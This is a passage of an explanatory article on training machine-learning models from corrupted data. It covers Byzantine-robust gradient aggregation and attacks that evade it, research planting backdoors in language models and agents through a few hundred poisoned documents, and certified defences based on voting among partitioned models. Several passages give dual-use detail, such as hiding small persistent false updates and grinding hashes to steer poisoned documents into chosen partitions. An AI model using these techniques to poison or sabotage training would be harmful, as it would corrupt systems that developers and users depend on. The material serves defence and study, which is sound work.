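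The weight of false items provably shrinks exponentially as the number of items grows. The proof requires that most items be honest and close together, and that the false ones be far from them and too scattered to form a rival cluster. These conditions suit accidental errors better than a coordinated attack.

When the conditions fail, a rule that rewards agreement can give false data extra weight, as it would with the photographs. In 10,000 dimensions, two honest photographs are typically about 141 units apart, because their random differences add up. A false photograph is also about 141 units from each honest one, but it is identical to the other false ones, so its average distance to the rest of the collection is about 140, slightly less than for a typical honest photograph. Filtering removes the false photographs because it compares the data with a known honest distribution, which would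 not produce such close agreement in one direction.

### When most of the data are false

If at least half the data are false, no method can guarantee a single accurate answer, but it may still be possible to narrow the answer down to a few candidates. Suppose the readings form three equal clusters, around 10, 20 and 30 degrees, and we know that a third of the readings are honest but not which ones. Any of the clusters could be the honest one, but a list of all three values is certain to include a good answer.

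Computer scientists call this list-decodable learning. The method must return a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. Charikar and colleagues showed how to do this efficiently in many dimensions, even when α, the fraction of honest data, is well below half. They reasoned that false data either resemble the honest data and do little harm, or differ from them, so that a program can separate the two.

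The list can be short because each false candidate needs enough supporting data to look real. If a tenth of the data is honest, a candidate is plausible only if about a tenth of the data could have come from a distribution centred on it. Candidates that are far apart cannot share much of this data, so at least half of each one's tenth must support it alone. There can therefore be at most 20 such candidates, or 2/α when a fraction α of the data is honest.

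The best candidate may not be very accurate. For data with a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, Charikar and colleagues proved an error bound of about σ/√α, up to logarithmic factors. With α = 0.1, that is about 3σ. As with filtering, the error does not grow with the dimension.

A small amount of trusted data can then select the right candidate. Charikar and colleagues called this combination the semi-verified model and suggested crowdsourced datasets and unreliable sensors as likely uses, since somebody can often check a few items by hand. Choosing among *m* candidates takes only about log(*m*) trusted points. To compare two candidates, a program draws a line between them and checks which one the trusted points lie nearer to along that line, so the number of dimensions doesn't affect how many trusted points it needs. Estimating a centre in 10,000 dimensions from trusted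 data alone, with a typical error of one standard deviation, would take about 10,000 trusted points.

The conversion also works in reverse. If three honest points are enough to learn something, a program can draw many random groups of three from the untrusted data and compute an answer from each. If a tenth of the data is honest, about one group in a thousand will be entirely honest, so a list of a few thousand answers will probably contain a good one.

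Until recently, it was unclear whether a longer list could make the best candidate much more accurate. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that it can when the honest data are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. To get a candidate within distance *r* of the true centre, the list needs about

exp(*C* log²(1/α) / *r*²)

entries, where *C* is a constant. They also proved that no method can manage with a substantially shorter list. The length does not depend on the dimension, but it rises very steeply as *r* falls. Halving the error raises the length to the fourth power.

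The table shows this for 10,000-dimensional data, a quarter of which are honest. All the unknown constants are set to 1, so only the pattern is meaningful.

| Allowed error | Length of list | Trusted points needed to choose from it | Trusted points needed without any untrusted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 | 31 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | about 10⁸³ | 19,000 | 1,000,000 |

In principle, the untrusted data can therefore replace most of the trusted data, but the method of Chen and colleagues needs far too much untrusted data to be practical. The amount grows exponentially with the length of the list, so even for the middle row, the number of points needed would have more than 900 digits. Their result shows what can be learned from corrupted data, but not whether a practical algorithm can learn it.

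## Can a model be trained when some participants send false updates?

Developers often split the training of a large model among many machines. Usually, a server holds the model and sends its current parameters to *n* workers. Each worker computes a gradient from its share of the training data and sends the gradient back. The server averages the gradients, adjusts the parameters and starts the next round. In federated learning, the workers belong to the owners of the data, such as hospitals or people with phones, who send gradients or similar updates so the data can stay with them.

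Each worker is a source with one vote per round, and the server is the trusted party that counts the votes. A corrupted worker can send any list of numbers as its gradient. To check a gradient properly, the server would have to repeat the worker's computation, which would defeat the purpose of splitting the work. In federated learning, the server can't repeat the computation because it doesn't have the data.

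If the server averages the gradients, a single corrupted worker can set the average to any value. Suppose there are seven workers, and an adversary who runs one of them knows what the other six will send. The adversary multiplies the average they want by seven, subtracts the other six gradients and sends the remainder. The server then computes the average the adversary wanted. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this attack works against any weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights.

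### Choosing a gradient with close neighbours

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule that keeps one gradient and discards the rest. They called it Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. To withstand *f* corrupted workers, the server does the following in each round:

1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of gradients, by adding up the squared differences in all the parameters.
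2. Give each gradient a score, which is the sum of its squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours.
3. Update the model with the gradient that has the lowest score.

The rule requires *n* > 2*f* + 2. Tolerating two corrupted workers therefore takes at least seven workers, including the corrupted ones, whereas a majority vote on a question with one right answer would need only five.

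For example, a model might have one parameter and seven workers, two of them corrupted. The honest gradients are 7, 8, 10, 11 and 12, which average 9.6. The corrupted workers send −100 and −648. A gradient's Krum score is the sum of its squared distances to its 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 nearest neighbours. For the gradient 10, these are 11, 12 and 8, so its score is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9.

| Gradient | Worker | Squared distances to all six others | Krum score (three nearest) |
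|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | honest | 440,525 | 26 |
| 8 | honest | 442,030 | 14 |
| 10 | honest | 445,082 | **9** |
| 11 | honest | 446,629 | 11 |
| 12 | honest | 448,190 | 21 |
| −100 | corrupted | **360,382** | 35,213 |
| −648 | corrupted | 2,462,510 | 1,159,665 |

Krum selects 10. The third column shows why its score leaves out distant gradients. A simpler rule would select the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Here that is −100, which would move the parameter in the wrong direction and about ten times too far. The two corrupted workers colluded to produce this result. One sent an extreme value to drag the average of all seven gradients to −100, and the other sent that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance to the group.

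A corrupted gradient can still win under Krum, but only if it is close to honest ones. At most one of its three neighbours can also be corrupted, so it must be close to at least two honest gradients. An honest gradient always has *f* + 1 gradients outside its neighbourhood. At least one of these is honest, and any corrupted neighbour is no further away than that one. Distances between honest gradients therefore limit the winning score.

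The proof holds only if honest workers draw their data from the same distribution and the true gradient is much longer than the typical error in one worker's estimate. With seven workers and two corrupted, the gradient must be over seven times as long as that error. The example doesn't meet this condition, since the honest gradients vary by about 2 around an average of 9.6. The condition also becomes harder to meet during training, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero as the model approaches its best parameters. Workers can compensate by using larger batches, which make their estimates more accurate.

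*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a bound without these conditions for a slightly altered Krum, which works whenever fewer than half the workers are corrupted. The squared distance between the selected gradient and the honest average is at most

6(1 + *f* / (*n* − 2*f*))

times the average squared distance of the honest gradients from that same average. With 100 workers, the factor is 6.75 for ten corrupted workers and 153 for forty-nine. Even the smaller figure allows the selected gradient to be about 2.6 times as far from the honest average as a typical honest gradient is.

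### Taking each parameter separately

Because Krum adds up differences over all the parameters, a large change to one parameter can go unnoticed among millions of small differences. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two rules that treat each parameter separately, the coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. For the seven gradients above, the median is 8. The trimmed mean drops the two lowest and two highest values and averages the rest, which gives (7 + 8 + 10) ÷ 3 = 8.3.

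To measure the cost of corruption, suppose that each of *n* workers has *k* examples from the same distribution and that a fraction ε of the workers are corrupted. For error functions shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, Yin and colleagues showed that no method can guarantee an error in the parameters below about

ε/√*k* + 1/√(*nk*).

The second term is the ordinary error from having only *nk* examples in total. The first is the error that corruption adds, and it doesn't shrink as workers join unless the corrupted fraction falls. It depends on √*k* because a single worker's honest error is about 1/√*k*, and a false gradient can be off by that much without standing out. The trimmed mean achieves this limit, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The median has an extra term of 1/*k*, because the median of skewed gradients differs from their mean however many workers there are.

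The table applies these formulas to a million examples divided in two ways, with all constants set to 1.

| Workers × examples each | No corruption | 10% corrupted, trimmed mean | 10% corrupted, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0021 |
| 10,000 × 100 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.021 |

Corruption does far more damage in the second row, which resembles training on phones. The figures also leave out the number of parameters, *d*. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) finds that, under weaker assumptions about how gradients vary, the error of these rules can be √*d* times that of the best possible rules. For a model with a billion parameters, that is a factor of more than 31,000. Separate medians have the same weakness when used to estimate the centre of high-dimensional data.

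### How small false updates add up

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an adversary can do much harm with gradients close to the honest ones, which early defences had assumed was not possible. The corrupted workers made small changes to many parameters, pushing in a consistent direction while staying within the natural spread of honest updates.

Suppose the honest gradients for one parameter average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, as they might late in training, and a fifth of the workers are corrupted and report −0.5. None of these false reports looks suspicious, because more than a quarter of the honest workers report something lower. Yet with many workers, the median moves from 0.1 to about −0.2, and the parameter moves the wrong way. The effect grows over many rounds, while honest errors largely cancel out. After 10,000 rounds, random errors with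 a standard deviation of 1 add up to about 100, while the steady shift of 0.3 adds up to 3,000.

Baruch and colleagues corrupted a fifth of the workers and reduced a model's accuracy by 50% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They could also plant backdoors without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. The adversary did not need to see the honest workers' gradients because it could estimate their spread from the data of the workers it controlled. The attack defeated Krum, the trimmed mean and a combination of the two called Bulyan, which uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of gradients, then averages the values nearest the median for each parameter. Bulyan needs at least 4*f* + 3 workers to tolerate *f* corrupted ones, so its defeat showed that requiring a larger share of honest workers was not enough.

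### Remembering what each worker sent

All of these rules judge each round afresh. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this is a fundamental weakness. If a rule would give the same result after shuffling the workers' names in every round, then some error remains however long the training lasts. For a bowl-shaped error function with curvature μ, and honest gradients with variance σ², the remaining error is at least of the order of

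εσ²/μ.

If gradients arrive without names, the server cannot distinguish a fifth of the workers pushing downwards from honest gradients with a lopsided distribution. Attaching the sender's name to each gradient lets the server detect that the same workers are always on the low side.

The remedy of Karimireddy and colleagues is for each worker to send a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. Engineers call this average momentum, and many already used it to speed up training. In each round, worker *i* computes its new gradient *gᵢ* and updates its average:

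new *mᵢ* = β × old *mᵢ* + (1 − β) × *gᵢ*.

The number β, between 0 and 1, determines how far back the average reaches. With β = 0.99, it covers roughly the last 100 gradients. The honest workers' random errors are independent from round to round, so averaging 100 of them reduces their standard deviation from 1 to about 0.1. Averaging does not shrink the error in a false report that is consistently half a unit too low, so its distance from the honest average grows from half a standard deviation to five. To remain hidden, the adversary would have to shift its reports only about a tenth as far.

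The server still needs an aggregation rule, and Karimireddy and colleagues proposed centred clipping. The server subtracts its result from the previous round, *v*, from each worker's message. It shortens any difference longer than a chosen limit τ to length τ, then adds the average of the differences to *v*. If the previous result in the earlier example was 10 and the limit is 3, the seven differences become −3, −2, 0, 1, 2, −3 and −3. Their average is −1.1, so the new result is 8.9. Corrupted workers gain nothing by sending messages further than τ from *v*, and honest workers whose messages are unusual still have some influence.

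With momentum and a suitable aggregation rule, the average squared length of the true gradient after *T* rounds is at most about

√(σ²/*T* × (1/*n* + ε)).

This falls towards zero as *T* grows, so corruption slows training but does not stop it from succeeding. For 100 workers with a tenth of them corrupted, the term in brackets is 0.11 instead of 0.01, and training needs about eleven times as many rounds to reach the same bound. The proof for centred clipping covers at most 10% corruption, and its error bound includes a constant of 4,000, which the researchers had not tried to reduce. Results were more encouraging in their experiments, which trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five or eleven of them corrupted depending on the attack. Momentum generally improved every rule they tried, and centred clipping did best in almost every test.

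The argument works only if the adversary corrupts the same workers throughout. If it could corrupt a different group in each round, a worker's history would be uninformative. Karimireddy and colleagues noted that no method could then reach the right answer.

### When honest workers have different data

Hospitals treat different patients, and people type different things into their phones, so honest workers' gradients differ even without random error. Averaging each worker's gradients over time does not remove these differences. Suppose that one group of workers always sends +1, the other always sends −1, and one group has one more worker than the other. The true average is close to 0, but Krum and the median both return the larger group's value and ignore nearly half the workers.

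When honest workers hold different data, corrupted workers can exploit the differences without sending false gradients. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes an attack in which all the corrupted workers copy one honest worker. Each copy is a genuine gradient, so no filter can distinguish it from the original, but the aggregation rule gives that worker's data too much weight.

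Some error is unavoidable when participants may send false updates. For example, suppose ten workers are training a model with one parameter. Nine report data for which the best value is 0, and the tenth reports data for which it is 10. The best overall value is 1 if the tenth worker is honest and 0 if it is corrupted. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so whatever value it chooses will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

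Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let ζ² be the average squared difference between an honest worker's true gradient and the average of all the honest workers' true gradients. With a fraction ε of workers corrupted, no method can guarantee a final squared gradient below the order of

εζ².

Neither more rounds nor more data per worker can remove this error, because it comes from not knowing whom to believe.

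Many rules do much worse than this limit, and the researchers proposed bucketing to improve them. In each round, the server divides the workers at random into small groups, averages the messages within each group, and applies Krum, the median or another rule to the averages. If the workers' gradients are +1 and −1 in equal numbers, pairing them at random gives an average of 0 in about half the pairs, so the median is usually 0. Averaging in groups of size *s* divides the variance between messages by *s*. But one corrupted worker spoils its whole group's average. If two of twenty workers are corrupted, they can spoil two of ten pairs, which doubles the corrupted share from 10% to 20%.

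The table shows accuracy at recognising handwritten digits when the workers had different data. The first test had 20 honest workers and far more examples of some digits than of others. The second had 25 workers, five of whom copied an honest one.

| Rule | No corruption, % | With pairs, % | Copying attack, % | With pairs, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
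| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

In the first test, the protective rules lowered accuracy by up to 18 percentage points even when there was no attack. They largely ignored the rarer digits. Under the copying attack, the plain average did best, although it would have failed under a cruder attack. Centred clipping avoided most of the loss because it shortens unusual messages instead of discarding them. However, an operator has to choose the clipping limit, and the right limit depends on how much honest workers differ.

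Karimireddy and colleagues also found that the lower bound can be avoided if a model has enough parameters to fit every honest worker's data at once. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero as training succeeds, so honest workers come to agree and a false message stands out. They argued that modern deep learning models typically have enough parameters for this. A language model that sees most of its text only once seems less likely to fit all the data, because no set of parameters can predict everybody's next word perfectly.

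### Large models

Most of this research used image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. In September 2025, *Go With The Flow* (2025) described work on training large language models among Byzantine participants as "non-existent". Several projects have since worked on the problem.

Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026) studied federated fine-tuning of language models in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*. The aggregation rules with the best guarantees filter updates in the same way as the method for high-dimensional data. Huang and colleagues found that most of these rules cannot meet their guarantees for a language model, because finding the direction of greatest variance among so many parameters takes too much computation. The exception was RandEigen, which uses random low-dimensional projections of the updates instead.

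In their experiments, the participants were honest and the server was dishonest, the reverse of the usual roles. The participants trained on text that contained a watermark, a faint statistical pattern, so they could later prove that somebody had used their data. The server tried to remove it with robust aggregation. Most of the existing watermarks that survived plain averaging also survived two older filtering rules, but not RandEigen. A watermark did survive RandEigen when the participants adjusted their updates to resemble ordinary ones while keeping a small, consistent deviation. When 13.3% of the data carried the watermark, the chance of seeing so strong a signal in a model that had never trained on it was about 5 in 100 billion. At 3.3%, the chance was about 2 in 100, which is much weaker evidence.

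The result suggests that small but persistent updates, like those of Baruch and colleagues, can pass the strongest practical filter. It does not measure how well RandEigen resists sabotage, because the participants were not trying to damage the model. RandEigen can also remove the contributions of honest participants whose data are unusual, as it did when it succeeded against the earlier watermarks. It always removes some updates, even when the updates are already close enough together to meet its guarantee.

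### Training over the open internet

Other projects have let strangers contribute computers to training a model from scratch. They have relied more on a trusted component that tests or admits participants than on voting among gradients.

The largest of the recent runs produced Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each participant trained a copy of the model for 30 steps and submitted a compressed version of the total change. A validator applied submissions to the model one at a time and measured whether each reduced the error on small batches of data. It tested only some participants in each round, but kept a ranking of them over time. It also compared how much a submission improved the model on data it had assigned to that participant and on other data, to catch anyone who had copied a submission instead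 of doing the work. Finally, it scaled the selected submissions by their median size before averaging them, so that none could dominate.

On average, 24.4 participants were active in each round and 16.9 contributed to the update. The difference is not a count of dishonest participants, because the organisers capped contributors at 20 and kept spare participants ready. The finished model performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an older model of similar size trained in a conventional data centre. Open participation therefore did not prevent successful training, but passing a test with deliberate attackers would be stronger evidence of security. The validator's test could also miss a backdoor in an update that improved the model on ordinary text.

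Most participants cannot hold a whole model on their computers, so pipeline training divides the model's layers among them, and each participant passes its intermediate results to the next. Krum and the median cannot compare these results as they compare gradients, because each result goes straight into the next participant's computation and the server never combines them. An error near the start can also spread and make honest participants later in the pipeline appear to be at fault.

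In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) placed trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the results that pass through it and flags any that deviate too far. The system removes participants with repeated violations. The method worked in training runs with up to 176 workers and models of up to 4 billion parameters. Across more than 75 attack set-ups, it caught the most damaging attacks more reliably than weak ones. They measured damage by the model's overall error, so an attack that barely disrupts training counts as weak even though it could still leave a backdoor. They also assumed that honest participants handle the first and last layers and that only honest ones take part in an initial calibration period.

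The same company, Pluralis Research, ran an open pipeline system on a larger scale. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 contributed machines. A gatekeeper controlled by the organisers verified each machine's software before admitting it. This check could stop a participant from running an altered program, but a machine with the right software and a faulty processor would still send false results.

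Participants in such runs come and go, which makes it harder to learn from their history. The Agora run recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Karimireddy and colleagues assumed a fixed group of corrupted workers and suggested registering everyone in advance, to prevent one actor from posing as many (a Sybil attack). Covenant-72B's participants registered on a blockchain, but registrations there can change owners. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 registrations that had contributed, but a registration's good record did not guarantee that the same person still owned it.

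## Can training be arranged so that a few poisoned examples cannot change an answer?

Rules for combining gradients do little when the poisoned examples are scattered among honest workers, because each worker then correctly computes its gradient from partly false data. Another approach trains several models on separate parts of the data and has them vote on each answer. A poisoned example can then affect only the model that trained on it. Whether that is enough depends on how many poisoned examples an attacker needs.

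### How few poisoned documents are enough

Earlier studies of language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

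They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and text amount, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated every run with three random seeds, producing 72 models. Each poisoned document began with genuine text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended with several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

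At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra clean text did not weaken the attack.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make the switch work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

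These backdoors were simple, and the researchers did not give the models realistic post-training, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. When they simulated it by training models to answer German questions in English, the German-switching backdoor became much weaker or almost disappeared. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading ones, and that planting gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour such as stealing data.

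Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful backdoor, which made an agent download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned the pretraining text of models of up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor survived this clean post-training. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, or about half a million documents, and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts.

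The effect was much weaker with fewer documents. For a trigger made of rare characters, the same measure fell from 20% with half a million documents to 1.4% with 2,500, with one training run at each level. Harmful behaviour of this kind may therefore need far more than 250 documents. The experiment cannot show whether the number stays constant as datasets grow, because Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text.

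An attacker also has to get the poisoned documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines text that anyone can post in public discussion areas of websites. It presents a way to estimate how much of this text survives web crawling and developers' filters, and concludes that poisoning training data this way is feasible. If filters remove some of the posts, the attacker has to publish more than the number needed in the training data.

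### Voting among models trained on separate data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a method that guarantees an answer against a limited number of changes to the training data:

1. Apply a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns data into a number, to each training example. Use the result to assign the example to one of *k* parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
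3. Give each new input to all the models, and return the label with the most votes.

For photographs, the hash function added up all the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by *k*, the number of parts. With 250 parts, a photograph whose pixels add up to 1,204,387 goes to part 137. The assignment must depend only on the example itself. If a program assigned examples to the parts in turn, an attacker could insert one at the front and move all the others to different parts, which might change every model.

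Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random numbers that the training program used.

Inserting or deleting an example then changes one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose that the leading label has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*. An adversary does most damage by moving votes directly from the leader to the runner-up. After *m* changes, the leader has at least *a* − *m* votes and the runner-up has at most *b* + *m*, so the leader is certain to win as long as *a* − *m* > *b* + *m*, or

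*m* < (*a* − *b*)/2.

If 180 of 250 models vote for "stop sign", 40 for "speed limit" and 30 for other labels, the answer cannot be changed by *m* insertions or deletions as long as *m* is less than (180 − 40)/2 = 70. In the worst case, 69 changes would leave "stop sign" ahead by 111 votes to 109, and a 70th could tie the vote. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part. The certificate therefore covers up to 34 altered examples.

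The proof holds however the poisoning works, even if a single bad example gives the adversary complete control of a model, and even if the adversary knows the hash function and chooses which models to attack. The developer also does not need a clean copy of the data. If up to 69 of the existing examples are poisoned, deleting them would not change the answer, so they cannot have caused it.

A certificate does not guarantee that the answer is right. A photograph with a backdoor trigger in it is a different input from the original and needs its own certificate. If an attacker has planted the same backdoor in nearly all the models, the models will agree on the wrong label and the certificate will be large. The certificate will still be correct, because producing that result took many poisoned examples rather than a few. The hash spreads each supplier's examples over all the parts, so the method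 offers little protection against a supplier that corrupts every example it provides.

### What the protection costs

Using more parts allows larger certificates, up to about *k*/2, but gives each model less data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on three collections of small images. The table's last column gives the number of insertions or deletions after which at least half the test images still had a correct label.

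| Collection | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model, % | Accuracy of the vote, % | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2 | 44.5 | – |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 50 | 780 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
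| GTSRB | 100 | 390 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |

Handwritten digits are easy to learn, so the combined vote was useful even when each model trained on only 20 images. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, splitting the training data into 250 parts instead of 50 raised the largest possible certificate fivefold, but the models became so much worse that the typical certificate shrank. With 1,000 parts, the vote was wrong on most images even without an attack.

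Most of the loss comes from withholding images from the models. Levine and Feizi also tested a milder threat, an adversary who can change labels but not images. All the models could then use what a program had learned from the whole set of unlabelled images, and only the labels had to be divided among them. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, the vote was 89.0% accurate, and half the test photographs kept a correct label even with 392 labels changed. The improvement depends on trusting every image, which a developer who collects images from strangers cannot do.

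### Getting more from the same votes

Two later methods produce larger certificates from the same data. The first, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), lets the parts overlap. It divides the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to *d* models, so there are *d* times as many models, each trained on as much data as before.

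A poisoned example still reaches the same share of the models, but those models may now vote differently from one another. With 50 separate parts, an adversary can pick a model that votes for the leader and switch its vote to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 2 votes out of 50, or 4 percentage points. With 100 models and each example reaching two of them, the adversary gains nothing from a model that already votes for the runner-up. If one of the two does, the lead shrinks by only 2 votes out of 100, or 2 percentage points.

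The certificate therefore accounts for how the models that share each piece actually voted. For a given number of changes, this raised the share of test images with a guaranteed correct label by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the traffic signs. The largest gains required 32 times as many models.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes how the votes are counted. A model that votes for neither of the two leading labels still scores both, but a plain vote doesn't use those scores. In the paper's method, the first round selects the two leading labels, and in the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

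In the earlier example, 30 models voted for labels other than "stop sign" and "speed limit". If 20 of them score "stop sign" higher, it wins the run-off by 200 votes to 50, and an adversary who attacks only that round cannot succeed with 74 changes, compared with 69 before. But an adversary could instead try to get a weaker opponent into the run-off. The certificate has to hold against whichever attack needs the fewest changes, so it may be smaller than 74.

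Adding a run-off to the original method improved the guaranteed share by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST and slightly more than 3 on the other collections. The run-off needs no extra training. For CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, training took about 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47.3 hours for overlapping parts with *d* = 16. The run-off slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack, because it also counts the outputs of models that recognise the image poorly.

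Rezaei and colleagues tested another variant that trains several models on each part with different random seeds and averages their scores. Each part still has one vote, but that vote is more reliable. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test photographs guaranteed a correct label, using either 50 parts or overlapping parts of the same size.

| Method | Models trained | 5 changes, % | 10 changes, % | 20 changes, % |
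|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 50 | 58.1 | 46.4 | 19.4 |
| Overlapping parts | 1,600 | 61.3 | 50.3 | 19.9 |
| Overlapping parts, run-off | 1,600 | 62.6 | 52.6 | 22.0 |
| 32 models per part, run-off | 1,600 | 66.0 | 61.5 | 47.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the run-off added at most 3.7 percentage points to the variant with several models per part, so most of the jump in the last row came from having a more reliable voter for each part.

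All three papers used the same collections, none with more than 60,000 training images or 43 classes. Larger tasks could be harder to protect. ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs, has 1,000 classes, so dividing it into 50 parts would leave each model about 26 photographs per class.

The guarantees are also pessimistic about what an attacker can do. They assume that one example is enough to take over a model, which real attacks rarely achieve, and that the attacker can choose a new set of changes for each test image. Wang and colleagues found that the second assumption makes little difference when the attacker can make only one change. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, the plain vote was guaranteed to label 67.9% of test images correctly when each image was considered separately. When the same change had to apply to the whole test set, accuracy was guaranteed to be at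 least 68.8%.

### The lethal dose conjecture

There may be a limit to how many poisoned examples any such method can withstand. The lethal dose conjecture, proposed in 2022, states that if a learner needs *n* clean examples to predict accurately, then with *N* training examples it can withstand at most *N*/*n* poisoned ones, ignoring constant factors. The paper that introduced the conjecture proves it in several simple cases but not in general.

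For example, suppose that one photograph in 1,000 shows a rare road sign, and that seeing the sign once with its label is enough to learn it. A learner needs about 1,000 photographs, so *n* is 1,000. A collection of 100,000 contains about 100 photographs of the sign. If an adversary adds 100 more, all with the same wrong label, the two labels are equally common, and no method can determine which is right. The limit is therefore about 100, or *N*/*n*.

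Partition and voting comes close to this limit. If each part has roughly the *n* examples that a model needs, there are *N*/*n* parts, and the adversary has to corrupt about half of them. If the conjecture is true, cleverer ways of counting votes can improve the guarantee only by a constant factor. A larger improvement would require more data or a learner that needs fewer examples. In the experiments, better models helped more than better vote counting, which is consistent with the conjecture.

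Language models are a difficult case because they need so much text. If a developer divides 260 billion tokens into 100 parts, each part has 2.6 billion tokens, which at 20 tokens per parameter suits a model with 130 million parameters. Voting among 100 such models would be unlikely to match a single model with 13 billion parameters trained on all the text, so the developer would give up most of the ability that the full dataset could provide.

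### Spreading 250 documents over 100 parts

Suppose the developer accepts this loss and an attacker gets 250 poisoned documents into the data. With 100 parts, even a unanimous vote is certified against only 49 changes, so the certificate does not cover this attack.

Yet the attack might still fail. The certificate assumes that one document can take over a model, but the 250 documents are spread over 100 parts. If the hash scatters them at random, each part will receive two or three on average, and it is very unlikely that any will receive more than ten. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few to plant their backdoor in a model. If each part had a similar threshold, the attacker would need at least 100 documents in each of 51 parts, or 5,100 altogether.

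That assumes the attacker can choose which part each document goes into. An attacker who knows the hash function can do this by changing a comma and recalculating the hash until the document falls in the right part. The attacker could spread the original 250 documents over only 51 parts, with almost five in each. A secret hash function would prevent this, and the attacker would then need roughly 100 documents for every part, or 10,000 in total.

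No one has tested whether two, three or even five documents are too few to plant a backdoor in one of these models. Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned documents into a single model's training data, and their smallest model was over four times as large as the ones in this example. Hu and colleagues found larger models easier to poison, which is mildly encouraging for a scheme that uses small ones. But the number of poisoned documents needed also depends on the behaviour and on how the developer trains the model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with larger adjustments at each step, the number of poisoned examples needed to plant the German-switching backdoor fell from 90 to 20.

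### Certificates for text

Text classifiers can use the same kind of vote as image classifiers. TextGuard, presented in 2024, is designed to defend against backdoors triggered by a word or short phrase. It uses a hash to assign each word to a group, splits every text by group and trains one model on each group's words. A short trigger then reaches only a few of the models, but each model has to work with incomplete sentences.

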